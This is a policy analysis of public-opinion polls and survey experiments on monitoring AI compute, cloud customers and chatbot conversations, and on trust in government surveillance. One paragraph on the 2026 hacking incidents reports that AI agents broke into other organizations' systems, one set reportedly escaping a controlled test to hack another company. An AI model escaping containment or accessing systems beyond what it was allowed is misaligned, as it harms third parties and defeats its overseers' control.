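An older question from the institute did include opponents' arguments. The institute asked 1,053 people whether Congress should restrict Chinese companies' access to computing from American cloud providers such as Google and Amazon. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* gives the fieldwork date as May 3 but omits the year. The question mentions chip export controls that the Biden administration introduced "last year". The administration imposed such controls in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023, so the poll dates from 2023 or 2024.

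Respondents read that Chinese companies could get around the chip controls by renting computing power. They also read that restricting access might speed up China's own chip industry and harm business relations. Sixty-one percent wanted to restrict access, 10 percent did not, and 30 percent didn't know. Most respondents therefore supported restricting a foreign rival even after reading objections, though these were all about trade and industry.

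To enforce the restriction, a cloud company would have to identify all its customers to find out which are Chinese. The question does not include this detail, so a respondent who runs a small American business could have said yes without realizing that the rule might require a copy of her company's registration papers.

We found no polls, in the United States or elsewhere, on whether cloud providers should identify their customers, whether governments should have access to records of AI use, or whether companies should automatically scan chatbot conversations. Such polls may exist, but without them we can't say with confidence whether the public accepts or rejects these measures. In what follows, we infer public views from polls on related subjects.

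The closest of these is in the Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026). The Canadian pollster surveyed 4,005 adults from its online panel from March 11 to 17, a month after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account seven months before the shooting but had not alerted the authorities. The pollster asked whether the law should require companies to report "situations like this", in which someone discusses illegal or potentially illegal topics with a chatbot. Thirty-two percent said yes, even if the activity is only potentially illegal, and another 45 percent said yes, but only if it is illegal.

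Together, 77 percent support some duty to report, but the two groups want different things. An automatic scan produces suspicions, and only a third of Canadians clearly accepted a duty to report on suspicion. Talking about a crime is often lawful, and a company can seldom be sure whether a particular conversation is, so it could meet the condition set by the other 45 percent only by reporting very little or by guessing. The question also omits that a company would have to examine everyone else's conversations to find the few dangerous users. Because the poll came so soon after the shooting, 77 percent is probably nearer the upper end of the support such a question would get at other times.

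The Canadian business publication The Logic surveyed its subscribers and found that 77 percent favored requiring chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence, while nearly all had reservations about trusting those companies with their privacy. This suggests that people can support reporting without trusting the company that does it, although the subscribers' answers do not represent Canadians in general.

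Polls about children's use of chatbots also bear on identity checks. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,454 Canadians in late 2025, between 74 and 80 percent supported each of several safeguards for young users, including age verification and limits on data collection. Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids* reports a Leger poll in which 69 percent supported age restrictions on AI chatbots. To enforce an age limit, a company has to estimate or check the ages of its adult users too. This requires collecting more data about them, which is in tension with the wish for less data collection. Probably few respondents were considering that they might have to show their own identification.

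American pollsters have asked about the government using AI to watch people, which is a different question from whether anyone should monitor how people use AI. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, found that 70 percent agreed that AI monitoring of Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. Forty-six percent said the government should be able to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, also found majorities against warrantless surveillance. A court's approval would therefore probably matter to people if the government wanted their chatbot records. The polls don't cover companies that scan under their own policies.

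Of 13 areas in the Annenberg poll, Americans were most pessimistic about AI's effect on personal privacy and data security, where 6 percent expected good and 69 percent expected harm. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which large majorities of Americans familiar with AI worried about unintended uses of personal information. Concern about privacy can lead some people to want officials to inspect what chatbot companies do with users' conversations, and others to want officials kept away from those conversations.

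### Opposition to data centers

In 2026, opinion shifted most on data centers, which house AI chips. In the Annenberg poll, the share of respondents who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. In Georgia, 61 percent of likely voters opposed building more data centers. In the October Reuters poll, 56 percent of voters backed limits on their construction. Two-thirds of Canadians told the Angus Reid Institute that they would oppose a data center where they live.

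The reasons people give for opposing data centers suggest that they do not necessarily support tighter control over AI compute. Georgia's opponents mainly cited the environment, the quality of life nearby, and the use of water and electricity. Reuters also mentions noise and higher utility bills. Registering chips and identifying customers would not reduce noise or water use. Residents who want to stop a data center therefore have little reason to care whether its operator checks who rents the machines, and supporters of monitoring may be happy to see it built.

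People's views of AI in general also explain little of the opposition to local data centers. Annenberg found that 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. Yet 64 percent of the non-users and 60 percent of the heaviest users opposed local data centers.

The AI Policy Institute sees more of a link between data centers and AI safety. In its June 10–11 poll, 57 percent wanted to keep out a local data center with no AI-specific rules, and 21 percent would allow it. When the data center came with "guardrails", opposition fell to 38 percent, and the share who would allow it rose to 47 percent. The institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) calls this majority support, but 47 percent is less than a majority. It also reports that 72 percent of Democrats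 and 77 percent of Republicans would accept a regulated data center. Those shares appear to come from a separate question that asked people to choose between a regulated center and an unregulated one, with no option to refuse both.

The guardrails were also a bundle of safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. Some respondents may have chosen the package for the retraining. Still, the 19-point drop shows that AI rules can win over some opponents. It is unknown whether chip registers or checks on customers would do the same, because the institute did not offer them separately. The 78 percent who told Agsten and Bruine de Bruin that the government does too little to regulate data centers may also have been thinking of building permits and electricity prices.

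### Opinion after the hacking incidents

Starting in July 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, had broken into other organizations' computers. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If such incidents make people more willing to accept monitoring, they probably first make people more worried about AI.

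Annenberg's finding that general views of AI were stable cannot settle this, because its fieldwork ended on July 19, just as the first incident was becoming public. For the same reason, the incidents can explain little, if any, of the 12-point rise in opposition to data centers.

The October Reuters poll is a better test because it came after the disclosures and can be compared with a poll the same pollster ran before them, in August 2025. In October, 62 percent of voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in the earlier poll. Opposition to letting AI choose targets for military strikes did change, rising from 49 to 57 percent over the same period. Because the polls were fourteen months apart, they could have missed a dip in concern in the spring followed by a rise in the summer.

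Another Reuters/Ipsos poll, of 1,277 adults, found a small change over a shorter period. In September, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points, so the change may be chance. The August poll also came after the first disclosures. The news had reached people, since 69 percent said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

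Comparisons between pollsters are rougher, but most of them also suggest little change. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that six in ten registered voters already thought in January that AI use was moving too fast, close to the 64 percent of adults AP-NORC found in September. In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that 77 percent of voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

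The University of Southern California poll is the main hint that opinion has shifted. In October, 76 percent of its respondents said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, 8 points more than in Annenberg's summer poll. Sampling error could account for about 4 points of that gap. The two centers also used different panels and may have worded the question differently, so the rise could be partly real and partly due to these differences.

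General opinion of AI therefore seems to have changed little, perhaps because it was already so one-sided before July. Support for monitoring could still have changed. The AI Policy Institute asked about required review and the Chip Security Act in June, weeks before the first disclosure, and no known poll has repeated either question since.

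## Trust in government and support for surveillance

People can want powerful AI systems monitored and still object to whoever would do the monitoring. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 US adults by RAND, an American research institute, in March and April 2025. In the survey, 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or higher out of 10, and 48 percent gave it a 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage such systems, respondents most often answered "none of the above".

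### What RAND asked

The monitoring question asked how important it was that "a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit organization, oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities and monitor them for safety. Few people would object to oversight by an entity described as responsible. The question was also about monitoring the systems rather than their users, and it did not suggest that the monitor would learn customers' names or read their conversations. Sargent and colleagues conclude that policymakers will probably meet little resistance, in principle, to some form of oversight. That conclusion seems fair for safety checks on a developer's model, but the survey gives no evidence that people would also accept records of who rents chips or what people ask a chatbot.

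For the question about trust, respondents picked one of seven answers: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above. Among those who named an institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, and both were more popular than the US government alone. These respondents may still have trusted their government, since it would presumably belong to either partnership. They may have wanted someone to monitor the officials, or they may have found the word "partnership" more appealing than the alternatives.

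RAND asked who should "manage and operate" advanced AI systems, which is different from monitoring them. A respondent who said private firms should operate these systems could still want the government to inspect those firms, just as most people would let a bank run its own branches but want a government examiner to check its books.

"None of the above" is the hardest answer to interpret. RAND offered no "don't know" option, and Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a substitute for it. But taken literally, the answer means the respondent trusts nobody on the list. The difference matters because a well-designed institution might win over undecided people, while people who distrust every option might resist whichever one the government picked.

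### Who chose which institution

Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression to study these choices. This method estimates how each characteristic of a respondent relates to the odds of choosing a given answer instead of a reference answer, with the other characteristics in the model held constant. The reference answer here is "none of the above". For each of the other six answers, the model has the form

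ln(P(answer) ÷ P("none of the above")) = *a* + *b* × (rating of monitoring) + other terms

The other terms cover sex, generation, household income, and how the respondent rated the importance of US leadership in AI and the prospect of Chinese leadership. For a multinational partnership, *b* is 0.208, so each extra point on the monitoring scale multiplies the odds by e^0.208, or about 1.2, and five extra points multiply them by e^(5 × 0.208), or about 2.8. The table shows the same calculation for all six answers.

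| Answer | Coefficient *b* | Odds for a person who rates monitoring 10, relative to one who rates it 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 0.208 | 2.8 times as high |
| US government | 0.111 | 1.7 times as high |
| Public-private partnership | 0.023 | 1.1 times as high (not statistically significant) |
| Private firms | −0.097 | 0.6 times as high |
| No oversight necessary | −0.314 | 0.2 times as high |
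| Foreign government | −0.369 | 0.2 times as high |

The model estimates changes in odds, which differ from changes in probability. Suppose that among people who rated monitoring 5, five chose a multinational partnership for every ten who chose "none of the above". Among otherwise similar people who rated it 10, the model would predict about 14 for every ten. If five for every ten also chose the US government at a rating of 5, the model would predict about nine at a rating of 10. People who want more monitoring tend to trust both options more, and the association appears stronger for the partnership, although Sargent and colleagues do not report a direct test of that difference.

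The regression somewhat supports reading "none of the above" as "no opinion". People who cared less about US leadership in AI were more likely to choose "none of the above" over every other answer, including "no oversight necessary", which suggests that many of them weren't very interested in the subject. Women and people in households earning less than $25,000 a year were also more likely to choose it over either partnership. Lack of interest might explain this too, but so might a belief that none of these institutions works for people like them.

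Concern about China is associated with the opposite preferences from the wish for monitoring. People whose concern about Chinese leadership in AI was 10 had about twice the odds of choosing the US government as people whose concern was 5, and 1.7 times the odds of choosing private firms, but no detectably different odds of choosing a multinational partnership. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same survey, found about the same level of concern among people who knew AI well and people who did not. This concern probably reflects views of China more than views of AI.

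Support for a multinational body may also shrink once people hear what it involves. Gallup found that majorities of Americans favor multilateral cooperation in developing AI. But fathomai's *AI Governance* describes a survey by the AI policy group Fathom in which 83 percent supported slowing the development of AI with general human-level abilities until people understand the risks better, when the question mentioned no trade-off. Opinion split almost evenly when the question added international coordination, and support fell further when it said that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions, as an inspectorate with access to American data centers would require. Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to consider it important for the United States to be the leader in AI, by 54 to 34 percent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center 2026).

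### Distrust of government and of technology companies

CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in mid-May. Two-thirds thought that government policy certainly or probably would not make sure that people use AI appropriately. Majorities in every age group and at every education level agreed, as did most Democrats and independents. Republicans, whose party held the White House, were divided.

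These two-thirds of respondents do not necessarily oppose government monitoring. Some may think that officials are too close to AI companies to restrain them, others that Congress is too slow, and others that the government would abuse any power it got. The first group might welcome compulsory inspections, while the last would oppose them. A majority of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred required review to voluntary review, so many Americans evidently want the government to oversee AI but doubt that it will do the job well.

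*Fox News' Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a poll of 1,002 registered voters taken from June 12 to 15. Asked which was the greater threat to the country's future, 52 percent said big technology companies and 47 percent said big government. That 5-point lead is within its margin of error of about 6 points, so the two were effectively tied. In 2019, 35 percent had named technology companies and 58 percent the government, and the change since then is much too large to be chance. Six points of the companies' 17-point rise could come from a drop in voters who named neither, but fear of government clearly fell relative to fear of technology companies.

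This trend probably helps supporters of chip registers and customer identification, because the government would be watching companies that voters increasingly fear. It helps supporters of content monitoring less, because the company reads the conversations and the government receives the reports, and a person who fears either one has a reason to object. According to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*, only 15 percent of nearly 52,000 Americans surveyed by the AI company Anthropic trusted AI companies to make key decisions about the technology.

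Even before ChatGPT, more Americans wanted AI managed carefully than trusted any institution to manage it. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe 2020) reports a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans, 82 percent of whom agreed that AI or robots require careful management. No institution had a majority's confidence to manage AI in the public interest. Only 26 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government, compared with 41 percent for technology companies, though respondents trusted Facebook less than any other organization on the list.

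"The government" is also too broad a category, because people may feel differently about a scientific agency, the police and an intelligence service. In the same survey, 49 percent had confidence in the US military to develop AI, almost as many as trusted university researchers. Most people have probably never heard of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the American rules on AI chips, so polls on trust in government are weak evidence of how they would regard it.

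People who distrust the government may still want more regulation. Zhang and Dafoe cite research by Aghion and colleagues (2010), who found that people who distrust others in general tend to support government regulation more, even where they consider the government corrupt. Pitlik and Kouba (2015) later found that people favor regulation when they trust the government more than they trust major companies. On this account, a distrusted government could still get support for monitoring AI developers if people distrusted the developers more. That support would not extend to monitoring ordinary users, who are unlikely to trust the government more than they trust themselves.

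### Facial recognition in four countries

There are no comparable international studies of trust and AI compute, but there are several on other kinds of surveillance. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports an August and September 2019 survey of 6,633 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about facial recognition. Among those who had heard of the technology, 67 percent in China accepted its use in general, compared with 50 percent in the United Kingdom, 48 percent in the United States and 38 percent in Germany.

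Those figures are a poor measure of attitudes to surveillance, because most respondents had seen facial recognition on smartphones, where it usually unlocks the owner's device. The answers about who should manage the technology are more useful.

| Share who would accept facial recognition managed by | China | United Kingdom | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 60% | 47% | 37% | 35% |
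| Private companies | 17% | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Public-private partnerships | 53% | 51% | 58% | 48% |

Public-private partnerships were the most popular option everywhere except China, much as they were in RAND's survey. Kostka and colleagues suspect that respondents did not fully understand the choice, since private companies supply almost all state surveillance technology anyway. Monitoring AI also depends on companies, because a government that wants to know who rents chips or what users type has to get the information from them. Nearly every proposal is therefore a kind of public-private partnership. Respondents may have had in mind partnerships in which each side restrains the other, but a partnership could also consist of a company passing its customers' secrets to the police.

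Americans made little distinction between the government and private companies, with only 5 points between them. In the other three countries, the government led by at least 22 points. An arrangement in which the central government does the monitoring may therefore be acceptable in Britain without being equally acceptable in the United States.

Facial recognition in public places is more like content monitoring than chip tracking because it covers everyone who walks past. An operator of 10,000 chips is a company, and voters who distrust the government may not care much whether officials can identify it. Trust in government should therefore affect support most for measures that reach ordinary users, though nobody has tested this directly.

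The survey recruited respondents through more than 100 apps and mobile websites, which offered small rewards such as vouchers or premium content. These respondents were probably younger and more enthusiastic about technology than the general population, so the survey may overstate acceptance in all four countries.

A second article by Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, *Under big brother's watchful eye* (2023), found that people who trusted government institutions were generally more willing to accept facial recognition in public spaces. In all four countries, privacy concerns influenced acceptance more than trust did. This suggests that collecting less information might increase acceptance of AI monitoring more than giving the same information to a more trusted agency.

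*Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) compared facial recognition with COVID-19 contact tracing apps and China's social credit systems, which reward or punish people and companies for their conduct. It also found that less trust in government went with more doubt. In China, Germany and the United States, people who distrusted their government were more likely to doubt contact tracing apps. This is useful evidence because the apps served public health instead of policing, and people in Germany and the United States could choose whether to install them. However, the findings on facial recognition reuse the 2019 survey, so they do not independently confirm the earlier findings.

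Belief in a technology's benefits also predicted support for it. The strongest predictor of opposition to social credit was the belief that it does not help make companies follow regulations. Respondents who held this belief had about nine times the odds of opposing social credit. This estimate is very imprecise because only about 30 of the 2,209 Chinese respondents openly opposed the systems.

### Answers given under authoritarian rule

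Few Chinese respondents opposed facial recognition, but Kostka and colleagues acknowledge that some may have hidden their views for fear of reprisals, despite being promised anonymity. Researchers call this preference falsification. For true acceptance in China to be as low as in Germany, more than four in ten of the Chinese respondents who said they accepted the technology would have to have been insincere. Matching the British figure would require one in four, so preference falsification could more easily explain the gap with Britain.

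Kostka thinks some people in China choose a neutral answer when they have doubts, and she counts neutral respondents as doubters in one of her measures. This raises the Chinese share of doubters about facial recognition from 9 to 34 percent. She applies the same rule in every country, which raises the German share from 32 to 63 percent, and China still has the smallest share of doubters. But if neutral answers conceal doubt only in China, the right comparison is 34 percent there with 32 percent in Germany, and the two countries hardly differ.

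Still, some Chinese respondents voiced objections. Open opposition to facial recognition was more than three times as common as opposition to social credit or contact tracing, and only 17 percent would accept private companies managing facial recognition. Criticizing a company may be safer than criticizing the government. People's behavior provides another check on the survey answers. The city of Suzhou promoted a "civility code" as part of its social credit system but dropped it within days because of strong protest. Chinese citizens have also sued companies for improperly collecting their facial data.

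Sincere survey answers can also depend on what the government allows people to learn. Chinese state media have presented facial recognition as a way to catch corrupt officials, while critics have less freedom to describe its risks. Someone who knows only the official account may sincerely support the technology, and a more anonymous survey would not change their answer. High approval under these conditions is weak evidence that the same people would approve after an open debate, and even weaker evidence that people in a democracy would.

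### Whether trust causes acceptance

If trust makes people accept surveillance, a government could gain support by choosing a trusted monitor or by behaving well enough to earn trust. A study of six European countries, cited by Kostka and colleagues, suggests a plausible mechanism. People who trusted political institutions tended to think that surveillance technology improved their security, while those who worried about the government's intentions mainly saw a threat to their privacy. Trüdinger (2019), in *Perceptions of Threat and Policy Attitudes*, notes that researchers on terrorism had paid hardly any attention to this second group, who may feel threatened by intrusive government measures themselves. Trüdinger and Steckermeier (2017) had earlier focused on political trust and information in *Trusting and controlling?*, a study of German attitudes to surveillance policies.

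But the correlation could arise in other ways. Someone who dislikes surveillance may lose trust in a government because it spies on people. Support for the governing party, or a general respect for authority, could produce both trust and acceptance. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which makes their answers to unrelated questions correlate.

Statistical controls do not fully solve the problem and can create a new one. Kostka's models hold constant whether people think a technology improves security or violates privacy. If trust affects support by changing those beliefs, the models underestimate its effect.

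Trust also doesn't always predict attitudes to technology. Zhang and Dafoe found no detectable relationship between people's trust in government, companies or international bodies and their support for developing AI, although trust had predicted support for genetically modified food and nanotechnology. This finding doesn't contradict the surveillance studies, because it concerns developing AI rather than monitoring it, but it is a reason not to assume that their results apply to monitoring compute.

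Changes in opinion over time are better evidence that trust affects support for surveillance than correlations at a single point in time. Democrats and Republicans shifted their views of the National Security Agency's surveillance programs when the presidency changed hands, which suggests that trust in whoever is in power has some effect. If so, support for an AI monitoring scheme could reverse after an election even if the scheme stayed the same. The scheme's designers can do little about that, but they can decide whom it covers, which may also affect support. Ziller and Helbling's *Public Support for State Surveillance* (2021) reports survey experiments in four European countries in which support rose when the measures were targeted.

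## Experiments on how monitoring is designed and described

The designers of a monitoring scheme can decide whom it covers, what records it produces and whether a court must approve access to them. Most polls give every respondent the same description of a scheme, so they can't show which of these choices people care about, but experiments that vary the description can. No known experiment has done this for chip tracking or for checks on cloud customers. The available evidence comes from experiments on AI rules in general and on surveillance of phones, emails and public places, and all of it measures stated support.

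### How a conjoint experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know what people would think of government access to chatbot records. They invent four policies by combining two features: whether officials need a court order, and how long the company keeps the records. They show each respondent two of the policies, picked at random, and ask which is better. In this invented example, the results are:

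| Policy | How often respondents chose it when they saw it |
|---|---|
| Court order, records kept 30 days | 66% |
| Court order, records kept five years | 54% |
| No court order, records kept 30 days | 46% |
| No court order, records kept five years | 34% |

On average, respondents chose the policies with a court order 60 percent of the time and those without one 40 percent of the time, a difference of 20 percentage points. Statisticians call this difference the average marginal component effect of the court order. Storage time can't explain it, because half the policies in each group had short storage and half had long. The same calculation for storage time gives 56 percent against 44, an effect of 12 points.

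Respondents had to pick one of the two policies on the screen even if they disliked both. The 20 points therefore do not mean that 60 percent of people support court orders, or that anyone would want any of the four policies. Researchers often also ask people to rate each policy separately to address this.

### Rules for AI in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in seven countries. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

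The table gives the effect of each feature on how often respondents chose a proposal, in percentage points. A negative number means they preferred the alternative, and an asterisk means the difference could be due to chance.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries and subjects | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Policing only, all countries | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
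| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

The purpose of the rules affected respondents' choices about four times as much as who made them or whether they were national or international. If the three effects are additive, respondents would choose an international, government-made rule for safety about 59 percent of the time, and a national, company-made rule for innovation about 41 percent of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg think the second combination, which was the least popular of the eight, resembles current American policy.

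Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. An agreement to monitor large training runs would need these two countries more than any others, so the preference for international rules in the pooled sample does little to help supporters of such an agreement.

The policing results are the most closely related to monitoring because AI is the means of surveillance. Before choosing, respondents read about facial recognition in public spaces, tools that predict where crime might occur, and systems that identify suspicious behavior. They also read that some people expect these tools to improve security, while others worry about bias, over-policing and privacy. Respondents preferred government rules to rules made by technology firms by 4.6 points, even though the police are part of the government.

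That result does not show that people want more government surveillance, because the proposals varied who would develop the rules but did not specify who would collect or see the data. "People's safety against AI harms" is also ambiguous in this setting. Respondents may have pictured a criminal whom the police fail to catch or an innocent person whom a camera misidentifies. Someone who pictured the innocent person would choose the safety proposal hoping for less surveillance.

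Respondents' preferences were also milder than their choices suggest. When they rated proposals from 1 to 7, a safety aim raised the average rating by only 0.2 points, and government authority by less than 0.1. Even the least popular combination scored about 4.5, on the supportive side of the midpoint. Respondents chose the first proposal shown 56 percent of the time, 12 points more often than the second, and this gap was about as large as the effect of a safety aim. Random assignment keeps this bias out of the estimates, but the bias suggests that many people did not weigh the proposals very carefully. About 39 percent failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made the estimated preferences slightly stronger.

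Confidence in the government did not predict support for regulating AI, but people with more of it had a stronger preference for the government, rather than technology firms, to do the regulating. Respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job also preferred the government more strongly, by nearly 9 points compared with people who had none of these. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this second comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds, legislators and senior officials, who mostly belong to the group with all three, may overestimate how much the public shares their preference for government control.

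### International enforcement

An international limit on training runs would need someone to check that countries keep to it. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a conjoint experiment in which hypothetical agreements had either no enforcement or domestic, multilateral or global enforcement. The agreements also differed in how many countries took part, who wrote the proposal and which risk it addressed. The survey took place in the summer of 2024 and covered 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China.

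Gallego and colleagues thought people might like enforcement for making an agreement more effective, or dislike it for taking away sovereignty. They report "strong support for some enforcement mechanisms", but this doesn't mean that support rose at every step from domestic to global enforcement. Broad participation appealed to respondents most, and they preferred the United Nations to lead.

The phrase "global enforcement" also doesn't convey that enforcement could be quite intrusive. Respondents were not told that foreign inspectors might enter their country's data centers. In the Fathom survey, support fell when the question spelled out the loss of national control. The two results are compatible if people support enforcement mainly when it applies to other countries.

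Respondents in the conjoint experiment particularly favored agreements to protect user data, although they named autonomous weapons and job losses more often than privacy when asked directly about their concerns. Gallego and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that people may expect governance to work better on privacy. Proposals to monitor AI could therefore meet resistance if a treaty organization asked cloud companies for customer records, because the public wanted an AI agreement partly to protect such data.

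The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation used a different method, giving all respondents the same information and arguments from both sides. Experts from both sides had reviewed the arguments. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the program's survey of 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025. Respondents considered a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control, and an international agency to enforce the ban.

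Majorities of 60 to 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that enemies could gain an advantage by using such weapons. The arguments in favor convinced 74 to 81 percent. After hearing both sides, 74 percent supported the treaty and its agency, with almost no difference between the parties. Most of the polls on AI cannot show that support holds up after respondents hear opposing arguments. Support for the treaty had been 81 percent in March 2024, and the drop is too large to be chance unless the earlier sample was much smaller.

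The survey was not a randomized experiment, and it asked about the ban and the agency together, so it did not measure support for the agency separately. A ban on killer robots is also easier to support than a ban on training a language model.

In the same survey, 74 percent wanted to require companies to tell the government, if it asked, how they had trained AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care. A majority found it convincing that this would be government overreach and violate companies' right to privacy, but more were convinced that auditors need the information. This is good evidence that Americans accept some inspection of developers after hearing the privacy objection. However, the proposal affected companies' privacy and required the government to ask first, whereas a system that scans everyone's conversations would affect individuals' privacy and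 operate without a request.

### Courts, targets and types of data

In July 2013, a month after leaks revealed how the US government collected telephone and internet data, polls conflicted on whether Americans approved. Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports an experiment that helps explain why. Interviewers asked 2,002 adults by telephone whether they would favor or oppose the government collecting data from nearly all calls or emails in the United States, and randomly varied four details of the description.

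Support was 12 points higher when the description included court approval and 9 points higher when it called the program part of anti-terrorism efforts. Support was also higher for collecting metadata, such as the date, time and phone numbers of a call, than for collecting recordings or the text of emails. Whether the program covered phone calls or emails made almost no difference.

Support for the program ranged from 41 percent with the most favorable description to 16 percent with the least favorable, in which the government collected content and the interviewer mentioned neither courts nor terrorism. If the effects simply add up, collecting metadata instead of content accounts for only about 4 of those 25 points. This estimate is rough because only about 250 people heard each combination, but it suggests that a court's approval raised support more than leaving out the content did.

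A law on chatbot records that gave officials only the times when someone used a model might therefore gain less support than its designers expect, while one that required a warrant might gain more. Court approval made mass collection less unpopular, but most people opposed the program or were unsure about it under every description.

The phone and email program covered nearly everyone. The survey experiments in Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom varied whom surveillance would affect, and found more support for targeted measures. In 2019, respondents read that governing politicians wanted stricter surveillance laws, with a system that would combine data from communications, video cameras and facial recognition. Some also read that the measures would affect only potential criminals, others read that they would affect the whole population, and the rest read nothing about who would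 be affected.

Limiting the measures to potential criminals raised support by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations, depending on the country. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, this would move about 8 to 14 percent of people from opposing or neutral to supportive. Saying that the measures covered everyone made no detectable difference compared with saying nothing, perhaps because people had already assumed it. A government would therefore gain support by saying that a measure applies only to potential criminals, where that is true, and wouldn't lose much by admitting that a measure applies to everyone.

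Describing the targets as "potential criminals" makes monitoring sound more acceptable, because almost no one thinks the phrase includes them. It also leaves out how the authorities would find these people. A chatbot company that reports only suspects to the police may still have scanned all its users. Rules for cloud computing could more easily be limited to a few customers, since providers already know which ones rent thousands of chips. But those customers would be monitored because of their size and not because they were suspected of anything, and the European experiments did not test support for that kind of targeting.

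When respondents read that independent specialists had found the system to be by no means secure against data theft, support fell by 0.19 to 0.37 standard deviations, about as much as targeting raised it. Reading that specialists were debating its security had a much smaller effect. Supporters of a chip registry or identity checks therefore have a reason to invest in security before any data leaks, since a credible report of weaknesses could cancel the support gained by targeting. A reminder of recent terrorist attacks raised support by at least as much as targeting did, but that effect depends more on events than on how the monitoring is designed.

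The public seems to care less than lawyers do about some differences in how monitoring is used. German researchers asked about police systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Demand for regulation did not depend on whether the police analyzed images live or afterward, or on whether they wanted to catch criminals or protect public events. People who expected discrimination wanted stricter rules, while those who trusted the police and AI were less likely to want a ban.

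There is less evidence on foreigners, who are the main targets of American rules on cloud computing. In a poll by YouGov (2025), 84 percent of Americans found it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists. Most Republicans, but fewer Democrats, also accepted monitoring international students, journalists and politicians. AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023) reports continued opposition to warrantless surveillance of phone calls and emails both inside and outside the United States. Neither poll randomly varied the target. Together they suggest that people accept surveillance more readily when the target is under suspicion than when the target is foreign, at least for private communications. People might have less sympathy for a foreign company renting chips than for a foreign student.

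Acceptance may also depend on whether a person or a machine does the monitoring. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) gave college students in two regions of China different information about surveillance operations. He found that digital surveillance was less likely than in-person surveillance to undermine trust between people, and argues that it offends less because no person intrudes on private life. If the same holds for chatbots, users may object less to an automatic scan than to an employee who reads what the scan flags. However, the students lived under an authoritarian government, and an automatic scan that leads to a police report does eventually involve a person.

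The effect of time limits is the least settled. *Public preferences for internet surveillance, data retention and privacy enhancing services* (Potoglou, Dunkerley and colleagues, 2017) reports a choice experiment, run in a Europe-wide survey, on how people weigh the storage of internet data against other features. But a legislature could limit how long data is stored without putting an expiry date on the law itself, or do the reverse. Researchers have also run conjoint studies of pandemic surveillance, though the emergency may have influenced respondents' answers.

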